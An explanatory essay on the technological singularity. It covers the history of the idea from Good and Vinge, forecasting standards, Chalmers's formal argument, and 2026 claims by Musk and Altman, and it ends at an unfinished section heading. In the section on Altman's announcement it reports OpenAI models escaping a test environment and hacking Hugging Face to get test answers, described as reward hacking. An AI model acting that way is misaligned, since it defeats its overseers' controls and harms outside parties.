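# Is the Technological Singularity a Real Forecast? The Case For and Against Machines Surpassing Human Intelligence Within Ten Years

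## What the singularity is said to be

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine intelligence far above the human level makes the future very different from the past and hard to predict. In most versions, machines reach that level by helping to build their own successors, and each generation arrives sooner than the one before. Some people think the singularity is possible but give no date. Others expect it within ten years, by the end of 2036, and a few heads of AI companies say it may already have happened.

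The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero, because 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Writers on technology borrowed the term loosely and used it for different things.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, a founder of computer science who had died the year before. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote in *John von Neumann* that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

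This remark is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought, though people often cite it as the origin of the idea. It is one sentence long, it is Ulam's paraphrase, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. The lines just before it concern von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that did most to popularise the term, Vinge (1993) conceded that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity.

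In the late 1940s, von Neumann began to ask how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his conclusion that there is a critical size of "complication". A machine below that size can only build machines simpler than itself, while above it construction "can become explosive", with each machine able to build others more complex than itself. He had no exact definition of complication, and he was writing about assembling parts, so his idea is only a precursor to the later argument.

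The argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also guessed at a date, but the argument does not depend on it.

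The step from Good's definition to a better machine is hard to fault, because the definition already contains most of it. The step from one better machine to an explosion is harder to defend, because each new machine must design a better one and the gains must not shrink too fast. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the machines would improve forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first gain. Good's argument also starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, and it does not cover how to build one.

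### Three meanings of one word

Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were blending separate theories of the singularity into "Singularity paste". He sorted the theories into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change*, the view he linked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, it holds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that anyone can use them to predict roughly when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

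The *event horizon* is Vinge's view, and according to Yudkowsky it is the original meaning of the term. Human brains have produced all progress so far; once technology improves on brains, the future will differ in kind. The strong form holds that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as good. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play chess at its level. (You could still have predicted that it would beat you. The limit is on describing what such a mind does, and it leaves open when one will appear.)

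The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, Yudkowsky compares this to nuclear fission, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

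The three core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but the strong claims conflict. Extending the historical growth of computing power to 2099, straight through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that nothing beyond that arrival is predictable and the claim that progress would leave the old curve once machines were doing the research. This conflict matters for forecasting because a smooth curve can be used to estimate a date, while the intelligence explosion describes a mechanism without a date. A writer who takes the year from a curve and the aftermath from an explosion therefore needs to explain how the two fit together.

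The term also has a strict mathematical sense. In *From AGI to ASI*, a long report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that exponential growth never produces a singularity, since a quantity that grows by the same percentage every year is finite in every year. Hyperbolic growth does produce one. Its growth rate rises as the quantity rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called a vertical asymptote. Nothing physical does that, and the DeepMind group expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S shape well before the asymptote. They accept that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any very rapid take-off.

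In 2026, people use the term even more loosely. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems hacking outside computers and solving open problems in mathematics. Those are striking abilities, but neither is a feedback loop. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, called the claim "laughable", arguing that the singularity means a step beyond a machine that can do anything an expert can. His definition concerns a level of ability, so he and Musk could agree on every fact and still disagree about the word. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anil Seth made a more useful objection. An exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so feeling that we are at a turning point is no evidence that we are.

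### Human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Human-level AI is a system that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define it by different standards. Genewein and colleagues require it to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that a system should do as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Years of progress could separate these two standards, so a date for AGI means little unless its author specifies the standard.

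A superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. This excludes a program like AlphaGo, which is superhuman at the board game Go but can do nothing else. DeepMind's definition is stricter than most. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise the human standard would keep rising as tools improved, and in the extreme case people could match any superintelligence by first building one of their own.

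Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process by which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. It is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. Zhang and colleagues describe the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and RSI as the mechanism that drives that process. RSI is broader than a program rewriting its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, the loop can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres.

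Researchers disagree about how much of this has to happen before it counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some authors use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the building of better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people. The METR researchers stopped using RSI as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is. That seems wise, since RSI already exists under the loosest definition, but nobody has shown the strictest form, which needs no human work.

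### What AI research consists of

Whether AI can improve AI depends on what AI research requires. A typical piece of research begins with an idea, such as a new way of choosing the text from which a model learns. Researchers write the code, train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. They then judge whether the gain is real and whether it will hold in a model thousands of times larger, since many changes that help small models fail in large ones. If they conclude that it will, the change goes into the next full training run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such a run can take three months or more.

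Improving AI takes ideas, code, experiments, data, computing power, and judgement about what to try and what to believe. A capable AI system can already supply code and some of the ideas, and it may eventually supply the judgement. It cannot produce chips by reasoning alone, and it can shorten a training run only by finding a more efficient way to train.

Progress in one ingredient therefore says less than it seems to about progress in the whole. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, replied that this is not eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. (He still infers, if the new code is as good as the old, that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done.)

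AI could soon make research labor abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But these systems would run on chips that their experiments also need. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over whether far more research labor can make up for a fixed supply of the other things research needs.

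Computing power can grow too, but more slowly. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip design, or speeds up chip manufacturing. The software loop has the shortest delay because a better model can be used immediately to develop the next one. The manufacturing loop has the longest because factories have to be built first.

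### Four claims that travel together

People who argue about the singularity in ten years are usually arguing about four things at once:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up feeds on itself, so that each gain brings the next one sooner.
3. Machines come to surpass people generally, and not only in a few fields.
4. This happens by the end of 2036.

There is much better evidence that AI speeds up research than that the speed-up compounds. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as the compiler. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips without any explosion. Chan and colleagues accept the comparison but argue that AI differs in how much of the work it does. As it takes over a growing share of research tasks, each advance speeds up a growing share of the whole.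 They judge, however, that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

A compounding loop would not guarantee general superiority. It might run out of data or chips while machines were still weak in many areas, or it might produce systems that are superb at mathematics and programming but mediocre elsewhere. Ordinary steady progress would also eventually produce general superiority without a compounding loop, if nothing stopped it.

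Sceptics, too, often doubt different things. In the news explainer *RSI Is the New AGI*, Arun Rao of UCLA doubts the timing, expecting "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, points to "data and compute bottlenecks", which cast doubt on the self-improvement loop itself.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI models will become central to building new ones but rejects the idea that this will lead to runaway improvement. It predicts that friction will reduce the gains, with more repetition and waste as a company adds more agents and computing power, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

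An engineer might share that view of the loop and think that AI tools have doubled the pace of research in her field. She expects the pace to stay at double because the remaining problems get harder about as fast as the tools get better. She accepts that AI speeds up AI research and that machines will surpass people generally, but she denies that the speed-up feeds on itself. If systems that surpass people at nearly everything were thirty years of work away at the old pace, she would expect them in fifteen years, around 2041. If they were sixteen years of work away, she would expect them in 2034, inside the ten-year window, without an intelligence explosion.

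## From science fiction to dated prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, came to the idea of the singularity partly through a problem in writing stories. One of his first, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), follows a chimpanzee that researchers have made as intelligent as a human. A human author can write that character because its mind is like his own. If the character were a human whose intelligence had been raised by the same amount, the author would have to invent thoughts that he could not have.

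In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described how writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real science, came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed godlike civilisations millions of years ahead, but their careful extrapolations now showed the future becoming unknowable soon. Even a story about empires within the solar system had to explain why nobody had built a superhuman mind first.

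Vinge designed several novels to get round the wall. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people sit out the crucial years inside spheres in which time stands still. When they emerge, Earth is empty. Some of them think humanity moved on to a higher form of existence, others suspect that something killed everyone, and the reader never finds out. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the galaxy is divided into zones whose laws of nature limit how intelligent anything there can be, so human characters can have adventures in a universe that also contains godlike minds. *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set where such minds are impossible. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) used it to illustrate a future in which the singularity never happens and people rely on software thousands of years old.

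These plots work no matter when the singularity happens, or whether it happens at all, so a novelist can't be wrong about it in the way a forecaster can.

### What a forecast needs

A forecast needs an event defined clearly enough that people who disagreed beforehand would agree afterwards about whether it happened. Forecasters call the written conditions for this resolution criteria. A forecast also needs a date or window, because a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can never be proved wrong, and a probability, because "may" could mean 2% or 90%. It should rest on a mechanism that people can check before the deadline, and the forecaster has to be willing to be scored.

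One common method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 90% scores 0.81 and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One score proves little, since a good forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. The singularity would happen at most once, so nobody can build up a long record of forecasting it, which makes the early checks more important than usual.

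IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that in July 2026 traders on Polymarket, a betting site, put an 11% chance on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of the year. This prediction has a date, a probability and money staked on it, but it doesn't measure whether OpenAI has built AGI. The company could announce AGI without having built it, or build it and not say so.

The best-known statements about the singularity do unevenly on these tests:

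| Statement | Event | Date | Probability | Early check | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | By the end of the twentieth century | Over 50% | None | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of several routes | Within 30 years; also 2005–2030 | "Surprised" if outside the window | Growth of computing power | 30-year claim wrong, window open |
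| Kurzweil | Human-level machines; a merging of people and machines | 2029; 2045 | No figure usually quoted | Growth of computing power | Both open |
| Altman and Musk, 2026 | Undefined | Already here | Stated as fact | None offered | No agreed way to tell |

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so any probability above 50% earns him a worse Brier score than a forecast of 50% would have. But if he meant 55%, forecasts like his should fail almost half the time. His mechanism is weaker than his probability, because the feedback loop he described begins only once the machine exists, and a reader in 1980 could not have used it to judge whether the forecast was on course.

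Vinge opened his 1993 essay with the claim that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". Later in the essay he wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence to be created within thirty years, and that didn't happen. A defender could say that the opening claim was still right, because by 2023 there was enough computing power and only the software was missing.

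Vinge added the wider window because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. "Thirty years from now" means a later date each year, so he gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

That is a stronger commitment than it may look. Suppose "surprised" meant that he gave the window nine chances in ten, spread evenly over its 26 years, and split the remaining tenth equally between the years before and the years after. By October 2026, about 15 of the original 100 percentage points still lie inside the window and 5 lie beyond it. Anyone who kept that forecast and merely crossed off the years gone by would now give three chances in four to superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030. (Putting the whole tenth after 2030 lowers this to three in five.)

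Vinge never gave such a number, and his confidence is hard to infer from his writing. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked several scenarios from most to least probable, while calling any bet "really foolish". He put a very sudden take-off first, followed by no singularity at all because people never learn to manage complex software. By 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that avoids catastrophe. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) repeated that judgement and kept the 2005–2030 window. The top item on a list of five might have a probability of 30%, whereas someone who would be surprised by any other outcome presumably has a probability nearer 90% in mind.

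Vinge's forecast did better on early checks. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw processing power of a brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost exactly Vinge's window. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if they were right, growth in computing power would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate enough of the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". In 2010 he judged that hardware was still keeping pace with Moravec's estimate.

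This supports only half of the forecast. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", and in 2005 he described how it might fail. The effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so going from a thousand units of computing power to two thousand would gain no more than going from one to two. Exponential growth in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do. He listed symptoms to watch for, including the failure of large software projects and demand for hardware falling behind supply. Few other singularity forecasters have said so plainly what failure would look like.

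Vinge's definition of the event was a bigger problem because it covered more than AI. It also included computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, people closely coupled to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. When someone raised the network version at an AI conference in 1982, Vinge recalled, a member of the audience said he figured it had happened centuries ago. That view is reasonable if a society with its libraries and markets counts as a superhuman intelligence.

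The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when hardware would match it. That deadline, about 2033, has also not yet passed.

Ray Kurzweil popularized the term. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, he predicts human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence around 2045. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince human judges by typed conversation that it is a person. The bet's written rules require long interviews with the judges. Even if Kurzweil wins, the result might not show that machines have reached human-level intelligence. Anil Seth told Live Science that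 the Turing test measures "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence".

The 2045 date has no comparable test, since people could disagree for decades about whether humans had merged with machines. It also falls nine years after the ten-year window ends. Someone who accepts both of Kurzweil's dates expects human-level AI by 2036 but not the singularity, so his predictions don't fully support the ten-year claim. The sixteen-year gap between the dates is also hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that machines better than people would follow soon after machines as good as people.

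### Announcing that it has happened

On 22 July 2026, Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made much the same claim in a podcast released three days later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and recalling that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

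In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that nobody claiming we had reached the Singularity had defined it, as far as he knew. He also noted that Musk had been saying such things since 2017. If the same statement fit the very different machines of 2017 and 2026, it can't be based on anything specific about them.

Other heads of AI companies have used the same terms but taken different positions. According to Shivam, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Huang has since dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up".

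Altman has been more careful in writing. In a June 2025 essay quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that even Altman believes we have passed the threshold. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's recent remark that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That remark is a much better forecast than the one on the podcast because it has a date and OpenAI could say today how it will measure the fraction.

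The 2025 essay also made two smaller predictions. Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots" that work in the physical world. The first has arguably come true, since a model from Anthropic helped to produce a counterexample in July 2026 to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for decades. *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, in The Indian Express, overstated the second by reporting that robots would be commonplace by 2027, so Altman's actual prediction could come true even if the one readers remember does not.

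The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence for the larger claim because it did not involve a feedback loop. The models, which showed alarming skill and persistence, were trying to find the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called this reward hacking, meaning that a system finds an unintended way to raise its score.

Altman's announcement could be true even if no one can tell yet. Bostrom compared the present moment to falling into a black hole, where a traveller passes the point of no return and "everything still seems the same as before". Seth likewise thinks that people could identify the singularity only in hindsight. These are good reasons not to dismiss Altman too quickly, but they don't support his claim, because someone who can't detect the singularity has no grounds for announcing it. The claim could at least be tested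 later if Altman wrote down now what people should see by 2030 if the world entered the singularity in 2026, and would not see otherwise.

### Forecasting something defined as unpredictable

Predicting when a singularity will arrive is different from predicting what will happen afterward. This distinction resolves most of the apparent contradiction in forecasting an event that would make the future unpredictable. Vinge made the same distinction in 2010. He thought people knew no more than before about the world after a singularity, but he called the run-up a "more tractable question".

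The separation works only if the definition of the event excludes its aftermath. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, as Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and Vinge replied. One of them, Bostrom, observed that the word combined superintelligence, extremely fast progress and unpredictability. He thought it a purely verbal question whether the first two would count as a singularity if people could still predict a good deal. A forecaster can avoid that question by predicting superintelligence, which people can test by what the system does. Vinge came close to this in 1998. He made two claims, of which only the first needs a date: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

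Several commentators thought Vinge had also overstated how unpredictable the aftermath would be. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction only means giving some futures a higher probability than others, and that physics already lets us do this. For example, a superhuman mind still could not send a signal faster than light. A contributor to *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) noted that even ants can predict some of what humans do.

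How quickly a singularity arrives affects whether forecasts of it can be checked beforehand. In 2005 Vinge distinguished a hard take-off, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, from a soft one, which would take years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. A soft take-off would supply years of evidence, but people would argue throughout about whether it had started, as they now argue about Altman's podcast. Forecasters who expect one can deal with this by choosing a threshold in advance, such as the share of AI research that runs without human work. A hard take-off would be easy to recognise afterwards but would show no trend beforehand, so forecasters who expect one have to defend the theory behind it.

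Hanson thought Vinge had not done this. Vinge supported the speed of the transition mainly by analogy, arguing that humans solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, so minds better than ours should bring a similar jump. In his post *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson complained that most people accept such changes over a billion years, while Vinge compressed them into a few years. He wrote that Vinge's willingness to consider a slower transition showed that he was reasonable but did not replace an analysis. I. J. Good's argument also lacks this analysis, and a comparison with the rise of humankind doesn't provide it.

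### The charge of fiction or faith

The psychologist Steven Pinker told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that being able to imagine a future doesn't show that it is likely, or even possible. He cited domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which futurists imagined when he was a child and which never arrived. Marcus criticized AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI takeover published in 2025. He compared it to a Netflix thriller and called its story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

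Pinker's complaint is stronger because it identifies a mistake in reasoning, while Marcus's is mostly about genre. AI 2027 is a story by design, but it gave dates, and its team publicly pushed them back when progress ran slower than the scenario, which a novelist would have no reason to do. Marcus's objection has more force against the scenario's level of detail. Each extra event makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. If a plot has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has about a one-in-three chance.

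Critics in the 1998 discussion more often objected that the singularity resembled a religion. The philosopher Max More thought it had the essence of Christian apocalyptic hopes, with technology supplying the excitement, and predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Anders Sandberg, who writes on the future of technology, worried about its effect on thinking, because people end discussions by saying that nobody can know anything beyond the singularity, much as a believer might by appealing to the will of God.

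Some enthusiasts bore this out. The novelist David Brin placed the idea in a long line of dreams of transcendence and warned readers to keep that history in mind. He then declared a singularity highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for one but doesn't make it more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and he had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005". He explained that 2005 was a target rather than a prediction, a distinction that companies often blur in their roadmaps today.

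Vinge took the religious charge with good humour. His own reaction to Yudkowsky showed him how attractive it is to hear that something is both wonderful and inevitable, and he noted that this pairing has driven many successful ideologies, true or not. When journalists asked him about a "Rapture of the Nerds" (in some Christian belief, the rapture is when the faithful rise to heaven), he answered that one of his scenarios, a world full of tiny networked computers, looked more like animism. He said religious analogies were everywhere because technology had begun to touch on the deepest questions about minds. That explains the resemblance to religion but doesn't show whether the belief is well founded.

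The usual reply is that an idea's origin has no bearing on whether it is true, which is logically correct. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who had dismissed the bomb because it came from science fiction would have been wrong. The idea of the singularity also comes only partly from science fiction, since Good was a statistician writing in a technical series on computers.

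But the reply is a weaker defense than its users tend to think. If people would find a story gripping whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them believe it is weak evidence for it. That applies to singularity enthusiasts, and also to a chief executive who has waited for this moment his whole life and has a product to sell. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, added that futurists had drawn exciting curves of population, then of energy use, then of expansion into space, and each time had chosen a quantity that was about to peak. Computing power, the curve of 1998, didn't peak as that pattern would suggest, so his warning failed in that case, but the habit he described is real.

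Wells's bomb and Pinker's jet-pack were equally fictional in their day. By 1939 physicists had experimental evidence that set the bomb apart. They had counted the neutrons that each split uranium atom released and found more than one, which a chain reaction needs. Yudkowsky compares AI to fission, and in his comparison the number to measure is how many further improvements each improvement sets off.

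## The philosophical argument and its missing date

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, included the number from Yudkowsky's comparison with fission in a formal argument. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) breaks I. J. Good's reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

He used three terms. "AI", in his special sense, is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

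1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the conclusion also allows for centuries. He chose these periods to keep the premises conservative, and a superintelligence in either 2035 or 2300 would fit them. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, so he would have considered a singularity by 2036 unlikely. He did think human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

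A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It might be a war or a shortage of resources. People or machines might also decide not to build a successor, or somebody might prevent them. Chalmers defined the term this narrowly because the claim that "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it" would be trivial. But he admitted in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the systems lacked the capacity. If AI systems knew how to build better ones but had to wait fifteen years for the chips, Chalmers's argument could still hold, but the ten-year claim would be false.

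He thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will, or active prevention. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

### Support for the premises

Chalmers expects human-level AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws. He argues that people will eventually be able to emulate it, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a system that behaves like a human counts as AI. Some philosophers deny that such a copy would understand anything, but Chalmers sets their objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. That is fair here, because a machine that designs better machines would change the world whether or not it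 had a mind.

Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent life may be an extraordinarily rare accident, yet anyone who wonders about it must live where the accident happened. Evolution's success on Earth may therefore be weak evidence of how hard the task is. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested his case mainly on emulation.

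To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can usually improve a working learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation probably isn't, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. So brain emulation, the method that best supports the claim that human-level AI will arrive, is the least helpful for going beyond that level. Chalmers replied that emulated researchers on fast hardware would help people find an extendible method. This problem matters less now than it did in 2010, because today's leading systems come from machine learning.

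Chalmers's definitions leave another gap, because AI only has to match an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one. He treated it as true by definition that extending the method would lead from AI to AI+, but the definition guarantees only some improvement. To reach AI+, the method has to keep working all the way from average human intelligence to beyond the highest.

He used Good's idea of repetition to get from AI+ to AI++. The first machine that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount, δ (delta). If that machine can build a successor that is better by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. This is mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes that all fall if the first one falls and each knocks over the next.

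### The proportionality assumption

The argument works only if each machine can build a more intelligent one. Chalmers therefore needs his "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

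Suppose that the most intelligent human scores 100 on some measure, that the first AI+ scores 110, and that superintelligence begins at 10,000. The outcome depends on what happens to the 10% gain:

| Gain per generation | Score at generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 14 | Reaches 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 110 | 161 | 259 | 380 | Generation 49 |
| Grows by a fifth each time (10%, 12%, 14.4%...) | 110 | 200 | 953 | 10,531 | Generation 14 |
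| Halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | 110 | 121 | 121 | 121 | Never |

If each gain is half the previous one, Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the score never reaches 122. Shrinking gains don't always create a ceiling, though. If the gains were 10% divided by one, two, three, four and so on (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), the score would eventually pass any number, but it would take more than 600 generations to double. A sceptic therefore doesn't need to show that improvement ever stops.

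The table shows progress in generations, not years. With steady gains, reaching 10,000 takes 98 years at two years per generation, but about 12 years at three months per generation. The proportionality thesis is equally true in both cases. To justify "soon after", Chalmers added only that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

He also described an older argument, the speed explosion, which does produce a date. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and all the doublings together four years. If intelligence also rises 10% with each doubling, infinitely many generations fit into those four years. The four-year figure comes entirely from the assumption about speed. By generation 49, the machines would have to run more than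 500 trillion times as fast as the first human-level ones. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out the infinite version, and argued only that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time.

Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example was Alan Turing, the computing pioneer. He suggested that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet seems to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

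### What is growing?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and was unimpressed. In a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he complained that Chalmers had "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ or AI++.

Chalmers did define them in the paper, but only by comparing them with people and mice. Those comparisons are enough to state the conclusion, but the proportionality thesis also needs a scale on which the sizes of gains mean something, and he didn't supply one. An IQ of 110 isn't 10% more intelligence than an IQ of 100, because IQ shows only where a person stands relative to other people. Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asked for a measure that fits people's intuitions, so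 Pigliucci's complaint remains a serious objection to a step the argument depends on heavily.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It starts with a specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. People might build a better programmer than themselves, and it might build a better one still. He then asks which other abilities would improve along with it. Scientific reasoning might, while the ability to make peace might hardly improve at all.

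This version is more useful than the original because AI companies are trying to automate programming, and programming ability is easier to measure than intelligence. Chalmers wrote that how closely the other abilities would follow programming ability was "a substantive open question", but he suspected that enough of them would to make an explosion interesting.

### The 2012 symposium

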